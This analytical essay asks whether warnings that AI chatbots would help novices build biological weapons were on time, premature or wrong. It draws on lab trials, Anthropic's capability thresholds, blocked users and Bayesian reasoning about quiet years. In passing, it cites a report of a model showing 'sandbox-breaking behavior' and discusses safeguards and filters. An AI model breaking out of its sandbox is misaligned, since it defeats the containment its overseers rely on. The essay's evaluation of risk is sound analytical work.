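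The study has other weaknesses. The same ten people did all the written tests, everyone knew which condition they were in, and SecureBio, which employs several of the co-authors, also created the VCT. Zhang and colleagues noted that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, and concluded that safeguards hardly limit dangerous use. That conclusion goes too far, partly because the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a safeguard that works well would probably have blocked few of its questions.

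### How both results can be true

Both studies used models from about the same time, so differences between the models cannot explain why one study found a large effect and the other found almost none. The tasks were different. A mistake on a test question loses one mark and affects nothing after it, whereas a wrong choice early on in the laboratory can ruin weeks of later work.

Someone can also make a large relative gain and still be wrong most of the time. Novices with models answered 27.7% of the VCT questions correctly, over five times the rate of novices without them. If a project depended on three such answers, without retries, novices with models would succeed about 2% of the time. The trial's participants could retry as often as they liked, and their decisions may have been easier, but they also needed several things to go right.

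Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can recognise and reject a chatbot's mistakes and ask better questions, while novices cannot. In the trial, heavy users of the chatbots did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

Hong and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published shortly before the trial, for the point that researchers have rarely studied whether high scores translate into better laboratory work. These two studies suggest that the high scores of 2025 reflected what models knew but were a poor guide to what a beginner could do with them. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to be unsure, but chatbots did not begin giving untrained people decisive help at the time the companies made their judgments.

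### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic's language nevertheless became firmer. With Claude Opus 4, it had said only that it could not rule the danger out. In February 2026, it released Claude Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", Transformer reported. Anthropic still said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

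The company now separates two dangers, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy. CB-1 is giving people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which would do more than existing ones to expand what even experts can achieve.

Which model reached CB-1 first depends on whether one counts the older ASL-3 threshold, which has almost the same definition and which Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. Under the new name, *CB Threat Models* lists the threshold as "likely crossed" for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. This is a stronger claim than "cannot rule out", and it falls within the period of Amodei's forecast.

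Anthropic has not treated any model as past CB-2, but on 26 May 2026 it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The older version, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, was about help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. "Not crossed" may therefore mean something different after May 2026 than it did before.

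Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and Anthropic added protections against the dangers covered by both. gentic.news argued that the gap in measurement between the two thresholds biases the result towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would encourage more caution.

Anthropic made the most recent judgment in November 2026, when it decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. The blogger Zvi quotes the company's test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the tests, specialists used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the specialists' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a model released in September. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new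 and which technical details mattered. Zvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it.

In October, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted its filing in *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully assist people trying to develop such weapons. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in these filings, so the wording is weaker evidence than a published trial.

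### Who Anthropic blocked

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Leong adds that those blocked included state-backed research groups (*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, 2026).

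The announcement suggests that some people with the skill to misuse biology use chatbots. It does not show that the chatbots gave them anything they lacked, and "could support" may also describe legitimate research that looks dangerous. Most of the 2023 warnings about chatbots concerned untrained people, but these users are closer to the sophisticated actors whom most of Transformer's experts feared more.

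Safeguards may have stopped some misuse, but they had gaps. Filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Claude Mythos 5.2, is stricter. It blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

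Drew Endy thought that September that chatbots still added little to biosecurity risk, and he was more concerned about models built specifically for biological research. Those models have advanced since the US National Academies found in March 2025 that none could design an entirely new virus. By August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford and the Arc Institute had announced that AI had helped compose complete, working genomes for 16 viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, but they come closer than any chatbot result to the engineered pathogens Matheny warned about in 2023.

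### Three readings of the evidence

The most favourable reading is that the warnings were on time. Amodei's forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026, and in that year Anthropic went from being unable to rule out the danger to calling the CB-1 threshold "likely crossed". This reading also has some support from outside the companies. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria.

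Anyone who holds this view has to explain why novices with Opus 4 gained so little in the laboratory. They can reply that the trial took place at the very start of Amodei's period and that models improved greatly over the following year, but then their case depends on 2026 models, which nobody has publicly tested in this way. They also have to treat "significant help" as equivalent to "all the missing pieces", which was Amodei's own standard.

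A second group can argue that the warnings are still premature. The trial found little uplift, the chats show that models gave bad advice at an important step, and newer models give better advice at that step. This group has to explain why Anthropic thinks CB-1 has probably been crossed. The most likely explanation is that the company is still judging from tests and expert opinion, the same kinds of evidence that made Opus 4 look more dangerous than it proved to be when beginners used it. The group must also accept that Amodei's date was too early if the capability had not arrived by July 2026.

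Alternatively, the warnings may have been wrong about what stops attackers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent "is not as simple as" following the first steps in a laboratory. Even people who master the laboratory work can fail later. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that the Aum Shinrikyo cult had made its nerve agent before it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, but had not worked out where and how to release it. Few of the many people with the necessary skills have ever tried to carry out such an attack.

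The transcripts are the hardest evidence to reconcile with this reading. About half of the people who got as far as requesting materials went wrong on a decision they could make at a desk, which should not have happened if knowledge were no longer scarce. Supporters of this reading also have to explain why the chatbot group was slightly ahead at 21 of 22 steps. A sceptic could reply that attackers lack motive more than skill, but Steph Guerra, who led RAND's August report on biosecurity, said that AI is lowering "technical, operational and motivational barriers" (RAND, 2026). RAND's announcement gives no measurement of the motivational part, which would be very hard to obtain.

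The evidence from 2025 best supports calling the warnings about untrained chatbot users premature, because a better model could remove part of what stopped those users. It is too early to say whether 2026 models have removed enough of it. The warnings may still turn out to be wrong about who is dangerous, since most of the people Anthropic blocked were trained scientists.

Active Site could help settle this by repeating its trial with current models and no filters. If the chatbot group finished several times as often as the internet group, the result would favour "on time", provided the models dated from before August 2026. If people made the right decisions on paper but failed in the laboratory as often as before, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. According to METR (2026), the first trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology question sets, but it also took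 four people more than a year. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time Hong and colleagues published the trial.

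## What years without a catastrophe show, in numbers

Because nobody has published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, many people judge the warnings by the fact that no catastrophe has happened. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's security service, said that AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons was "not yet realised", though it was the misuse he worried about most (reported in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*). How much the years without a catastrophe should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they were if the warnings were right.

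### The yearly chance

The *yearly chance* of an event is the probability that it happens at least once in a given year. Suppose a warning implies a 5% yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe. Each year then has a 95% chance of passing without one. If the yearly chance stays the same, the probability of three years without a catastrophe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Anyone who believed the warning should have expected that outcome, so it is very weak evidence against the warning. If the warning implies a 50% yearly chance, the probability of three years without a catastrophe is only 12.5%, so that outcome is strong evidence against it.

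The third column compares each warning with the view that AI will never cause a catastrophe, for someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely. The last column gives the number of years without a catastrophe that would have a probability below 5% if the warning were right.

| Yearly chance | Probability of three quiet years | Belief in the warning afterwards, starting from 50% | Quiet years needed |
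|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 96% | 49% | 199 |
| 5% | 86% | 46% | 59 |
| 20% | 51% | 34% | 14 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% | 5 |

The blog essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* applies the same calculation to weapons sent to Ukraine. In the essay's example, someone thinks it equally likely that each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike or no chance at all. After three new weapons and no strike, that person should still give the 2% theory a probability of 48.5%. The essay concludes that people who warn of small chances should lose trust slowly when nothing happens, while people who warn of near-certainties should lose it quickly.

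Medical researchers have a formula for small samples in which nothing went wrong. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses it for drug trials with few patients and no serious reactions. If *n* patients have all been fine, the highest risk still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With three years in place of three patients, the answer is 63%. By the usual statistical standard, then, three quiet years rule out only warnings that implied a yearly chance above 63%, and hardly anyone has issued one. (A popular shortcut, three divided by *n*, would give 100% here, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30.)

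Historians of war have the same difficulty with much longer records. Some see the decades since 1945 as a "long peace" that shows people have become less warlike. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated a world in which the underlying risk of war never changes. It found that the post-war pattern, one large war every 12.8 years on average, would have to continue for about another 100 years before it stood out from chance. Even if no large war had broken out after 2003, the pattern would have stood out only a few decades sooner.

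These calculations assume a constant chance of catastrophe, which is unrealistic for a technology that improves every few months. If the chance is rising, the early years are the least informative. The anti-caution essay compares this to a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient is fine each time and stops listening, then dies at 1,000 mg. Surviving the smaller doses was little evidence that a larger one would be safe.

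The not-yet explanation is an extreme case of a yearly chance that rises over time. If models could not help attackers in 2023 and 2024, AI added almost nothing to the danger in those years, and we would expect no AI-enabled catastrophe in them whether or not the warnings were right about later models. The count should start at the capability date, when models became able to help attackers. If that was the beginning of 2026 and the yearly chance has been 5% since, the probability of no catastrophe by the end of 2026 is 95%, compared with 86% for three years at the same yearly chance. Someone who uses "not yet" to exclude the early years has much less time without a catastrophe to explain, but has to count every year after the capability date in full.

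### Three hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A quiet period may also fit some explanations better than others. *Bayes' rule* gives the resulting change in belief. It multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A warning that AI will make a catastrophe possible within three years may be right and on time, premature, or wrong. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

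| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of a quiet period | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and on time | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.280 | 0.32 |
| Premature | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.35 |

The products sum to 0.865, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The hypothesis that was most probable at first is now slightly behind, but the three are so close that we have learned almost nothing from the quiet period about which is right.

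Even this example probably overstates how much the quiet years count as evidence. A 0.70 chance of quiet means a 30% chance of catastrophe within the period, or about 11% a year. The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected a much lower risk. They estimated that AI as good as top virologists would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. If "on time" means that AI adds those 1.2 percentage points a year, the chance of three quiet years is about 96%, and the probability of "on time" falls only from 0.40 to 0.39.

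The table's increase in belief in "premature", from 0.30 to 0.33, is easy to misuse. People who become more inclined to say "not yet" after the quiet years have not made a mistake, but the combined probability of the two hypotheses on which the danger is real fell from 0.70 to 0.65. Years without a catastrophe can make a late danger more plausible relative to an immediate one without making the danger as a whole more plausible, which would happen only if catastrophe were more likely without the danger than with it.

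The American politician Earl Warren made that mistake in February 1942. When a questioner at a congressional hearing pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that they were waiting for a coordinated strike. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains the error. A secret network might well lie low, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network, so it should have made Warren at least slightly less sure that one existed.

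### A threshold crossed inside the window

Developers' assessments of their models are evidence too, alongside the absence of reported harm. Suppose that, within the three years, a developer also judges that a model has crossed its threshold for dangerous capability. The probability of that judgment was, say, 0.8 if the warning was on time and 0.2 if the warning was premature.

The figure for "wrong" depends on why the warning was wrong. A sceptic who thinks beginners fail because they lack hands-on skill may still expect chatbots to do well on written biology tests. If developers use mainly such tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, that sceptic would also have given 0.8.

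| Hypothesis | Belief after the quiet period | Chance of crossing the threshold | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and on time | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Premature | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Wrong | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.46 |

"On time" and "premature" were equally likely before the threshold was crossed, and "on time" is now about four times as likely as "premature". The crossing did not change the odds between "on time" and "wrong". Both became more likely because "premature" became less likely, so a crossed threshold does not always count against the sceptics.

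The crossing would count heavily against a different sceptic, one who said that models would never get that far. If the crossing had a 0.2 chance under "wrong" instead of 0.8, the probability of "wrong" would drop to 0.18 and that of "on time" would rise to 0.66. What the sceptics predicted before the scores came in therefore matters a great deal.

A precautionary judgment, such as the one Anthropic made about Claude Opus 4, is even weaker evidence, because a company can make it well before the capability exists. If the chance of such a judgment were 0.6 even when the warning was premature, the three beliefs would have probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.38, not far from their values after the quiet period.

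To tell whether the warnings are on time or wrong, researchers need a result that the two sides would predict differently, such as the success rate of beginners in a laboratory. Active Site's trial provided one, and the Forecasting Research Institute recorded how forecasters reacted to it. Sixty-five forecasters estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 both before and after learning that chatbots had not helped novices finish the core tasks. After learning this, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

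That is a small shift, but years without a catastrophe would have produced a far smaller one. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5% has an average estimate of 0.90%. Three years without a catastrophe would lower it to 0.89%.

### The cost of a rolling horizon

Suppose a forecaster says in 2020 that there is a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe within two years. None happens, so she gives the same forecast in 2022 and again in 2024. By 2026, all three periods have passed without a catastrophe.

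If her probabilities were right, the chance of all three forecasts failing was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The multiplication is valid if each 50% already takes the earlier failures into account, and hers did, because she made each new forecast after watching the last one fail. Anyone who judges each forecast separately will miss how unlikely the three failures were together on her own numbers, because a single failure at 50% is not embarrassing.

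A colleague who said 10% each time would have given the six quiet years a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which is nearly six times the probability her forecasts gave them. A listener who trusted the two equally in 2020 should now put about 15% of their trust in her numbers and 85% in his. Her forecasts lose more credibility each time she renews the warning and the period passes quietly. After five such periods, the probability her forecasts gave to that outcome would be about 3%.

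The penalty is smaller if the periods overlap. If she had renewed the forecast in 2022, 2023 and 2024, the three periods would have covered only four years in total. Assuming a constant yearly chance, her forecast implies a 25% probability of four quiet years, so counting three separate failures would be unfair to her.

Her failed predictions are also stronger evidence against her dates than against her account of the danger. They show that she expects things too soon, but AI may still lead to harm in the way she describes. Checking that requires the other kinds of evidence.

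It can be reasonable to keep saying "soon" after a predicted event has failed to occur. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. The first drawer therefore has a 10% chance of holding the letter. After the searcher opens four drawers and finds nothing, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 17%, because fewer drawers are left. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

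If the letter has an initial probability *L* of being in a desk with *n* drawers, and *i* drawers have been found empty, the chance that it is in the desk is L(n − i)/(n − Li), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is L/(n − Li). Each empty drawer therefore lowers the chance that the letter is in the desk but raises the chance that it is in the next drawer.

If the drawers are years, a forecaster can reasonably say that next year is more dangerous than she used to think, as long as she also says she is now less sure the danger is real. This calculation depends on a fixed number of drawers. A rolling horizon adds a new drawer each time an old one turns out to be empty, so the search never gets closer to showing that the letter is somewhere else.

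### Quiet years with safeguards

The calculations so far have ignored what people did in response to the warnings. Doctors have the same problem with software that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts a patient with an infection will soon have dangerously low blood pressure. The staff give fluids and steroids, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level. Anyone who later compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the program exaggerates, and more effective treatment will make it look less accurate.

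Developers were acting against misuse during at least some of the years without a catastrophe. In September 2026, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that these included five biological cases, in which the company banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Nobody knows whether any of those users would have caused harm.

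If models without safeguards brought a 50% yearly chance of catastrophe and safeguards prevented nine catastrophes in ten, the yearly chance with safeguards would be 5%. The probability of three quiet years would then be 86% with safeguards and 12.5% without them. Three quiet years would therefore be strong evidence against the warning if the models had no safeguards, but with safeguards they are likely even if the warning is right. In the example with three hypotheses, safeguards that prevented two thirds of catastrophes would raise the chance of a quiet period to 0.90 for "on time" and 0.98 for "premature". The final beliefs would be 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, almost the same as at the start.

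This defence covers only models with working safeguards, and only the years in which those safeguards worked. The altered Llama 2 that Gopal and colleagues tested was too weak for its years without a catastrophe to prove much. But once a stronger model circulates without safeguards, each year without a catastrophe counts in full against a warning about models of that strength.

Years without a catastrophe cannot show that the safeguards worked, either. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly chance of a major epidemic at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to trick them into answering and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The chance of three years without a major epidemic is 96% at the first rate and 99% at the second, so a company that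 cites those years as proof that its filters worked is making the same mistake as a sceptic who cites them as proof that there was nothing to filter.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend "prediction under intervention", which means forecasting the outcome for each treatment the patient might get. The two figures from the survey come close to this, because they describe the same capability with and without safeguards. Years with safeguards in place test only the forecast that assumed them. Tests with the safeguards off check part of the forecast without them, but not how many people would try to misuse the model. For hospitals, Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest a randomised trial in which some units use the program and others do not, but no government will run a similar trial that exposes half the world's cities to unguarded models.

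## How "not yet" turns into a claim that nothing can refute

Forecasters should become less confident when a deadline passes and nothing has happened, but many look for a reason not to. In the second of two studies published in 1998, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected conditional forecasts from specialists in world politics. Such forecasts predict an outcome if certain conditions hold. Once events had shown who was right, he asked the experts how far they agreed with various defences of a failed forecast. One defence was that the forecast was merely "off on timing", because the outcome "has not happened yet but it soon will".

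Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with this defence more strongly than experts whose forecasts had come true, which is unsurprising because people who were right have nothing to excuse. But experts who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions also relied most on defences of this kind. This suggests that the defence didn't depend only on the facts of each case, since an expert's taste for simplicity should then hardly have mattered.

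Tetlock's forecasting project ran for almost 20 years. He used the name "hedgehogs" for experts who apply one big idea to everything. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, some hedgehogs complained that the questions had covered too short a period, because the long-term trend was clear even if particular events were not. But hedgehogs believed in different trends, and only a few of them could be right. Many experts also said that the outcome they predicted had nearly happened, though almost none of them offered that excuse for other people's misses.

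Tetlock also calculated how much each surprise should have changed the experts' minds, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes changed their minds by 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by only 19%. If an expert's confidence in a theory should have fallen from 60% to 40%, a typical fox would have ended at about 48% and a typical hedgehog at about 56%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a wrong prediction.

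Some predicted events do happen late, so "not yet" is sometimes correct. Until such an event happens, people who correctly expect it sound just like people making excuses.

### When a rescue is worth making

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. His example in *Science* (Popper, 1957) was Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight, which photographs of an eclipse could have refuted. Soothsayers, by contrast, "predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail". Popper accepted that supporters can always rescue a failed theory by reinterpreting it or adding an assumption, but he thought this made the theory less scientific. He wanted people to agree in advance on what would count as a refutation.

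Imre Lakatos, a younger philosopher of science, thought this too strict, because scientists rarely give up a good theory the first time it fails. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian may suggest that an unknown planet is pulling on it. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, approved of such rescues if they lead to new predictions that come true. Here the Newtonian can calculate where the unknown planet should be, and astronomers can look for it. He rejected explanations "cooked up after the event" that predict nothing new.

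By Lakatos's standard, a rescue like the not-yet explanation has to lead to new predictions. If models were too weak before, later models should pass tests that earlier ones failed. That has happened in cybersecurity, where Claude Mythos Preview completed two simulated attacks that no earlier model had finished. In biology, the explanation predicts that current models would help novices in the laboratory much more than the models of mid-2025 did. Nobody has published a trial that tests this prediction, so the rescue is reasonable but unproven.

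Lakatos also asked for patience with young theories, which may need decades to produce results, and did not think it dishonest to stick with a failing one as long as the record stays public. Such patience is a heavier burden when the theory is a reason to restrict a technology than it is in astronomy, because other people must live under the restrictions while they wait to learn whether the theory was right.

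### Moving the date or dropping it

The simplest way for forecasters to avoid being wrong is to set a later date, though they lose credibility each time a forecast period passes without the predicted harm. A new date is not always an evasion, however. The NCSC issued its second cyber forecast before the first had expired, and made it easier to refute by naming more specific capabilities and no longer assuming that there would be no breakthrough.

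Dropping a prediction's date is harder to notice than setting a new one. In July 2023 Amodei listed biological misuse among AI's medium-term risks, which he defined as those "we will face in two to three years". In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were "approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon. Fortune (2026) pointed out that he had been warning about such weapons for years.

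In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the cyber risks discovered in models like Mythos Preview would not be the last such problem, and that "biological risks may soon follow". The two-to-three-year period in his 2023 forecast had only weeks left. He did not say whether he expected the forecast to come true in that time, and he gave no new date. He did give a timeframe for AI in general, writing that he expected systems that amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if progress continued for "only a year or two longer".

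The change makes his warning harder to check. Anyone could compare the earlier forecast with the evidence in July 2026 and argue about whether models could fill in all the missing pieces, but "soon" has no deadline. It would be unfair to call the change an excuse for a failed forecast, since the forecast had not yet expired. The essay was also mainly about policy and referred readers to the January essay for details.

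It is also unclear what Amodei meant by the "biological risks" that would follow "soon". Anthropic lists its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons as "likely crossed" for Mythos Preview, the model Amodei used as his example of cyber risks that had already arrived. If he meant a model's ability to give that help, the biological risks had probably arrived too. If he meant attacks, or a danger as obvious as the cyber one, he was predicting something his 2023 forecast had not covered.

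The January essay is clearer about the difference between capability and harm. Amodei wrote that he would bet against attacks happening the instant they became widely possible, but that he saw a serious risk of a major attack over a few years and across millions of people. To his credit, he said this before he had any years without a major attack to account for. The claim would be easier to test if he had also said when the few years begin.

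### Lowering or redefining the threshold

A forecaster can also keep the date and change what has to happen by then. Amodei's standard in 2023 was that models would supply every missing piece. In January 2026 he wrote that, according to Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, models might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas. That is a much lower standard, because someone whose chance of success triples from 1% to 3% still has a 97% chance of failing.

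Even that claim may go further than the evidence. Anthropic's published trial of Claude Opus 4 scored written plans, none of which would have worked. If Amodei was referring to this trial, he was treating a better score as a better chance of success. The month after his essay, Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. But he hedged with "may" and "perhaps", and he did not claim that his 2023 forecast had come true.

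Developers have good reasons to revise their thresholds. Amodei wrote that when Anthropic commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from it. A developer that refused to change its list would be testing for the wrong things.

But making a threshold easier to cross can also make an old warning come true sooner, and making it harder lets a company go on saying "not yet". In May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold, seemingly making it harder to cross, and then judged that its next models had not crossed it. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by also saying whether those models would have crossed the old version.

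### GPT-2 and the lesser event

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and decided not to release it in full. Some AI researchers thought this was a wise precaution, while others were dismissive, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI withheld the model only temporarily (Scientific American, *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*). By June 2024, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for about $20, and much larger ones were openly available.

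Some people now say OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was right, citing the AI-generated junk that fills social media and its use to divide people. This harm is real and broadly resembles what OpenAI feared. But models far more capable than GPT-2 now write most of what worries people, and a flood of low-quality posts is less serious than fake news so convincing that nobody should have access to the model. At most, the defenders have shown that OpenAI was right to worry about language models in general, not that GPT-2 itself was too dangerous to release in 2019.

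OpenAI was deciding whether to withhold a particular model. If harm from any later model can prove that decision right, the decision was certain to look wise eventually, as long as AI kept improving and somebody misused it. The same reasoning would have justified withholding a model half as capable, or one from two years earlier.

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later joined Anthropic, is more critical of the decision than some of its defenders. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark compares predictions about AI to financial trading, where you may have the right idea about the future but "your likelihood of correctly timing the market is pretty low". He now thinks advocates should promote a few policies that would be useful in any future instead of relying entirely on one confident account of a risk.

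In April 2026 journalists compared Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview with OpenAI's decision about GPT-2. According to The Decoder, there was real evidence this time, because the model had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. That evidence supports Anthropic's caution, but it cannot show that GPT-2 was dangerous seven years earlier.

### Safeguards and weak models as alternating excuses

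When a year passes without the predicted misuse, someone who warned of it can say that the models were too weak or that safeguards worked, and each explanation can be right about a different period. Amodei wrote that Anthropic added a filter for bioweapons-related answers in mid-2025, when its tests showed that models were getting close to the point where they might pose a risk. On his account, the misuse didn't happen before mid-2025 because models were too weak, and safeguards could be part of the reason it hasn't happened since.

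The warnings become impossible to refute when their defenders switch between the two explanations for equally capable models. If a critic points out that a powerful model without safeguards has been available for a year, they can answer that it was too weak to matter. If another critic points out that equally capable models have crossed a developer's threshold, they can answer that safeguards prevented any harm. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they imply that the model without safeguards was too weak to be dangerous even though it was as capable as models that were dangerous.

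Popper called a prediction's influence on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led to Oedipus killing his father. A warning about AI can instead help prevent what it predicts, if developers heed it and add filters. Tests with the filters switched off are therefore a better check on the warning than the absence of attacks.

Safeguards are also a limited explanation for the lack of misuse, because they protect only the models that have them. Amodei wrote that some AI companies had not built filters like Anthropic's, and that companies with filters were not required to keep them. Filters make up nearly 5% of the running costs of some Anthropic models, so a competitor could save money by leaving them out. If a competitor's unfiltered model is as capable as a filtered one, people who credit filters for the lack of misuse have to explain why nobody misused the competitor's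 model instead.

### Sceptics who raise the bar

Sceptics can make their position just as hard to refute by demanding more each time a model does what they said it could not, and Amodei accuses them of doing so. He says they argued in 2023 that chatbots added nothing to what people could find on Google. He says that when models began to supply more, they "retreated" to objecting that models could explain theory but could not help anyone through the whole process of acquiring a weapon.

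He has a stake in this version of events, and he treats many people as if they were one person. In November 2023 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley already argued that laboratory experience was the real obstacle, so she did not retreat to that argument after losing an earlier one. In October 2023 Carter and colleagues, who were worried about AI, listed funding, infrastructure, materials and laboratory skill as barriers that would remain. An attack has many stages, and a critic who named the later ones at the start can fairly raise them again.

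The date of the first objection also matters. Amodei wrote that by the end of 2023 models were "clearly" providing information beyond what Google could give for some steps. Yet the RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024 found no statistically significant advantage from using a model, though a model could help with a few steps without changing the overall result. A sceptic who still argued in early 2024 that Google provided the same information was relying on the best public experiments of the time.

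The error is real when the same person keeps changing what would count as evidence of danger. A sceptic might say that chatbots will never be dangerous because novices cannot follow their advice in a laboratory. If a trial then shows novices succeeding with a chatbot's help, the sceptic might reply that they could not have bought the materials. If novices in another trial do buy the materials, the sceptic might reply that they would not have known how to release the agent. Each objection may be correct, but the sceptic is then as hard to refute as a forecaster who always says "soon".

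Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that the people who might benefit most from a model's help may never use it. Biological attacks could infect the attacker, are hard to aim and take months of patience. Better models would not overcome this objection, unlike the others, and a capability test cannot settle it. He calls this lack of motive "very flimsy protection", since the motive has to arise only once. A sceptic who relies on motive should therefore not count a null result from a laboratory trial as support, or a positive result as evidence against their case.

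### Katja Grace on false alarms

Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, thinks people are too quick to denounce a warning when the danger doesn't appear. If losing the flock to a wolf is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, a shepherd should be willing to raise up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. Most warnings about unlikely disasters will therefore not come true, even when the people giving them are being sensible. Grace worries that if one unfulfilled warning disgraces someone, people who see real dangers will keep quiet until it is too late.

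She sees the weakness in this defence. Someone whose warnings never come true can say each time that the event was unlikely anyway, which gives them, in her words, "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms". She proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. A forecaster who gives a hundred different dangers a 1% chance each should see about one of them happen. If none of the first five happens, that is very little evidence that the estimates were too high, but it would be strong evidence if none had happened after several hundred.

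Some of Tetlock's experts had made a similar argument, saying they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. According to Collins, Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for this, but the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. So we can test whether caution explains a bad record, and in that case it did not fully explain the hedgehogs' results.

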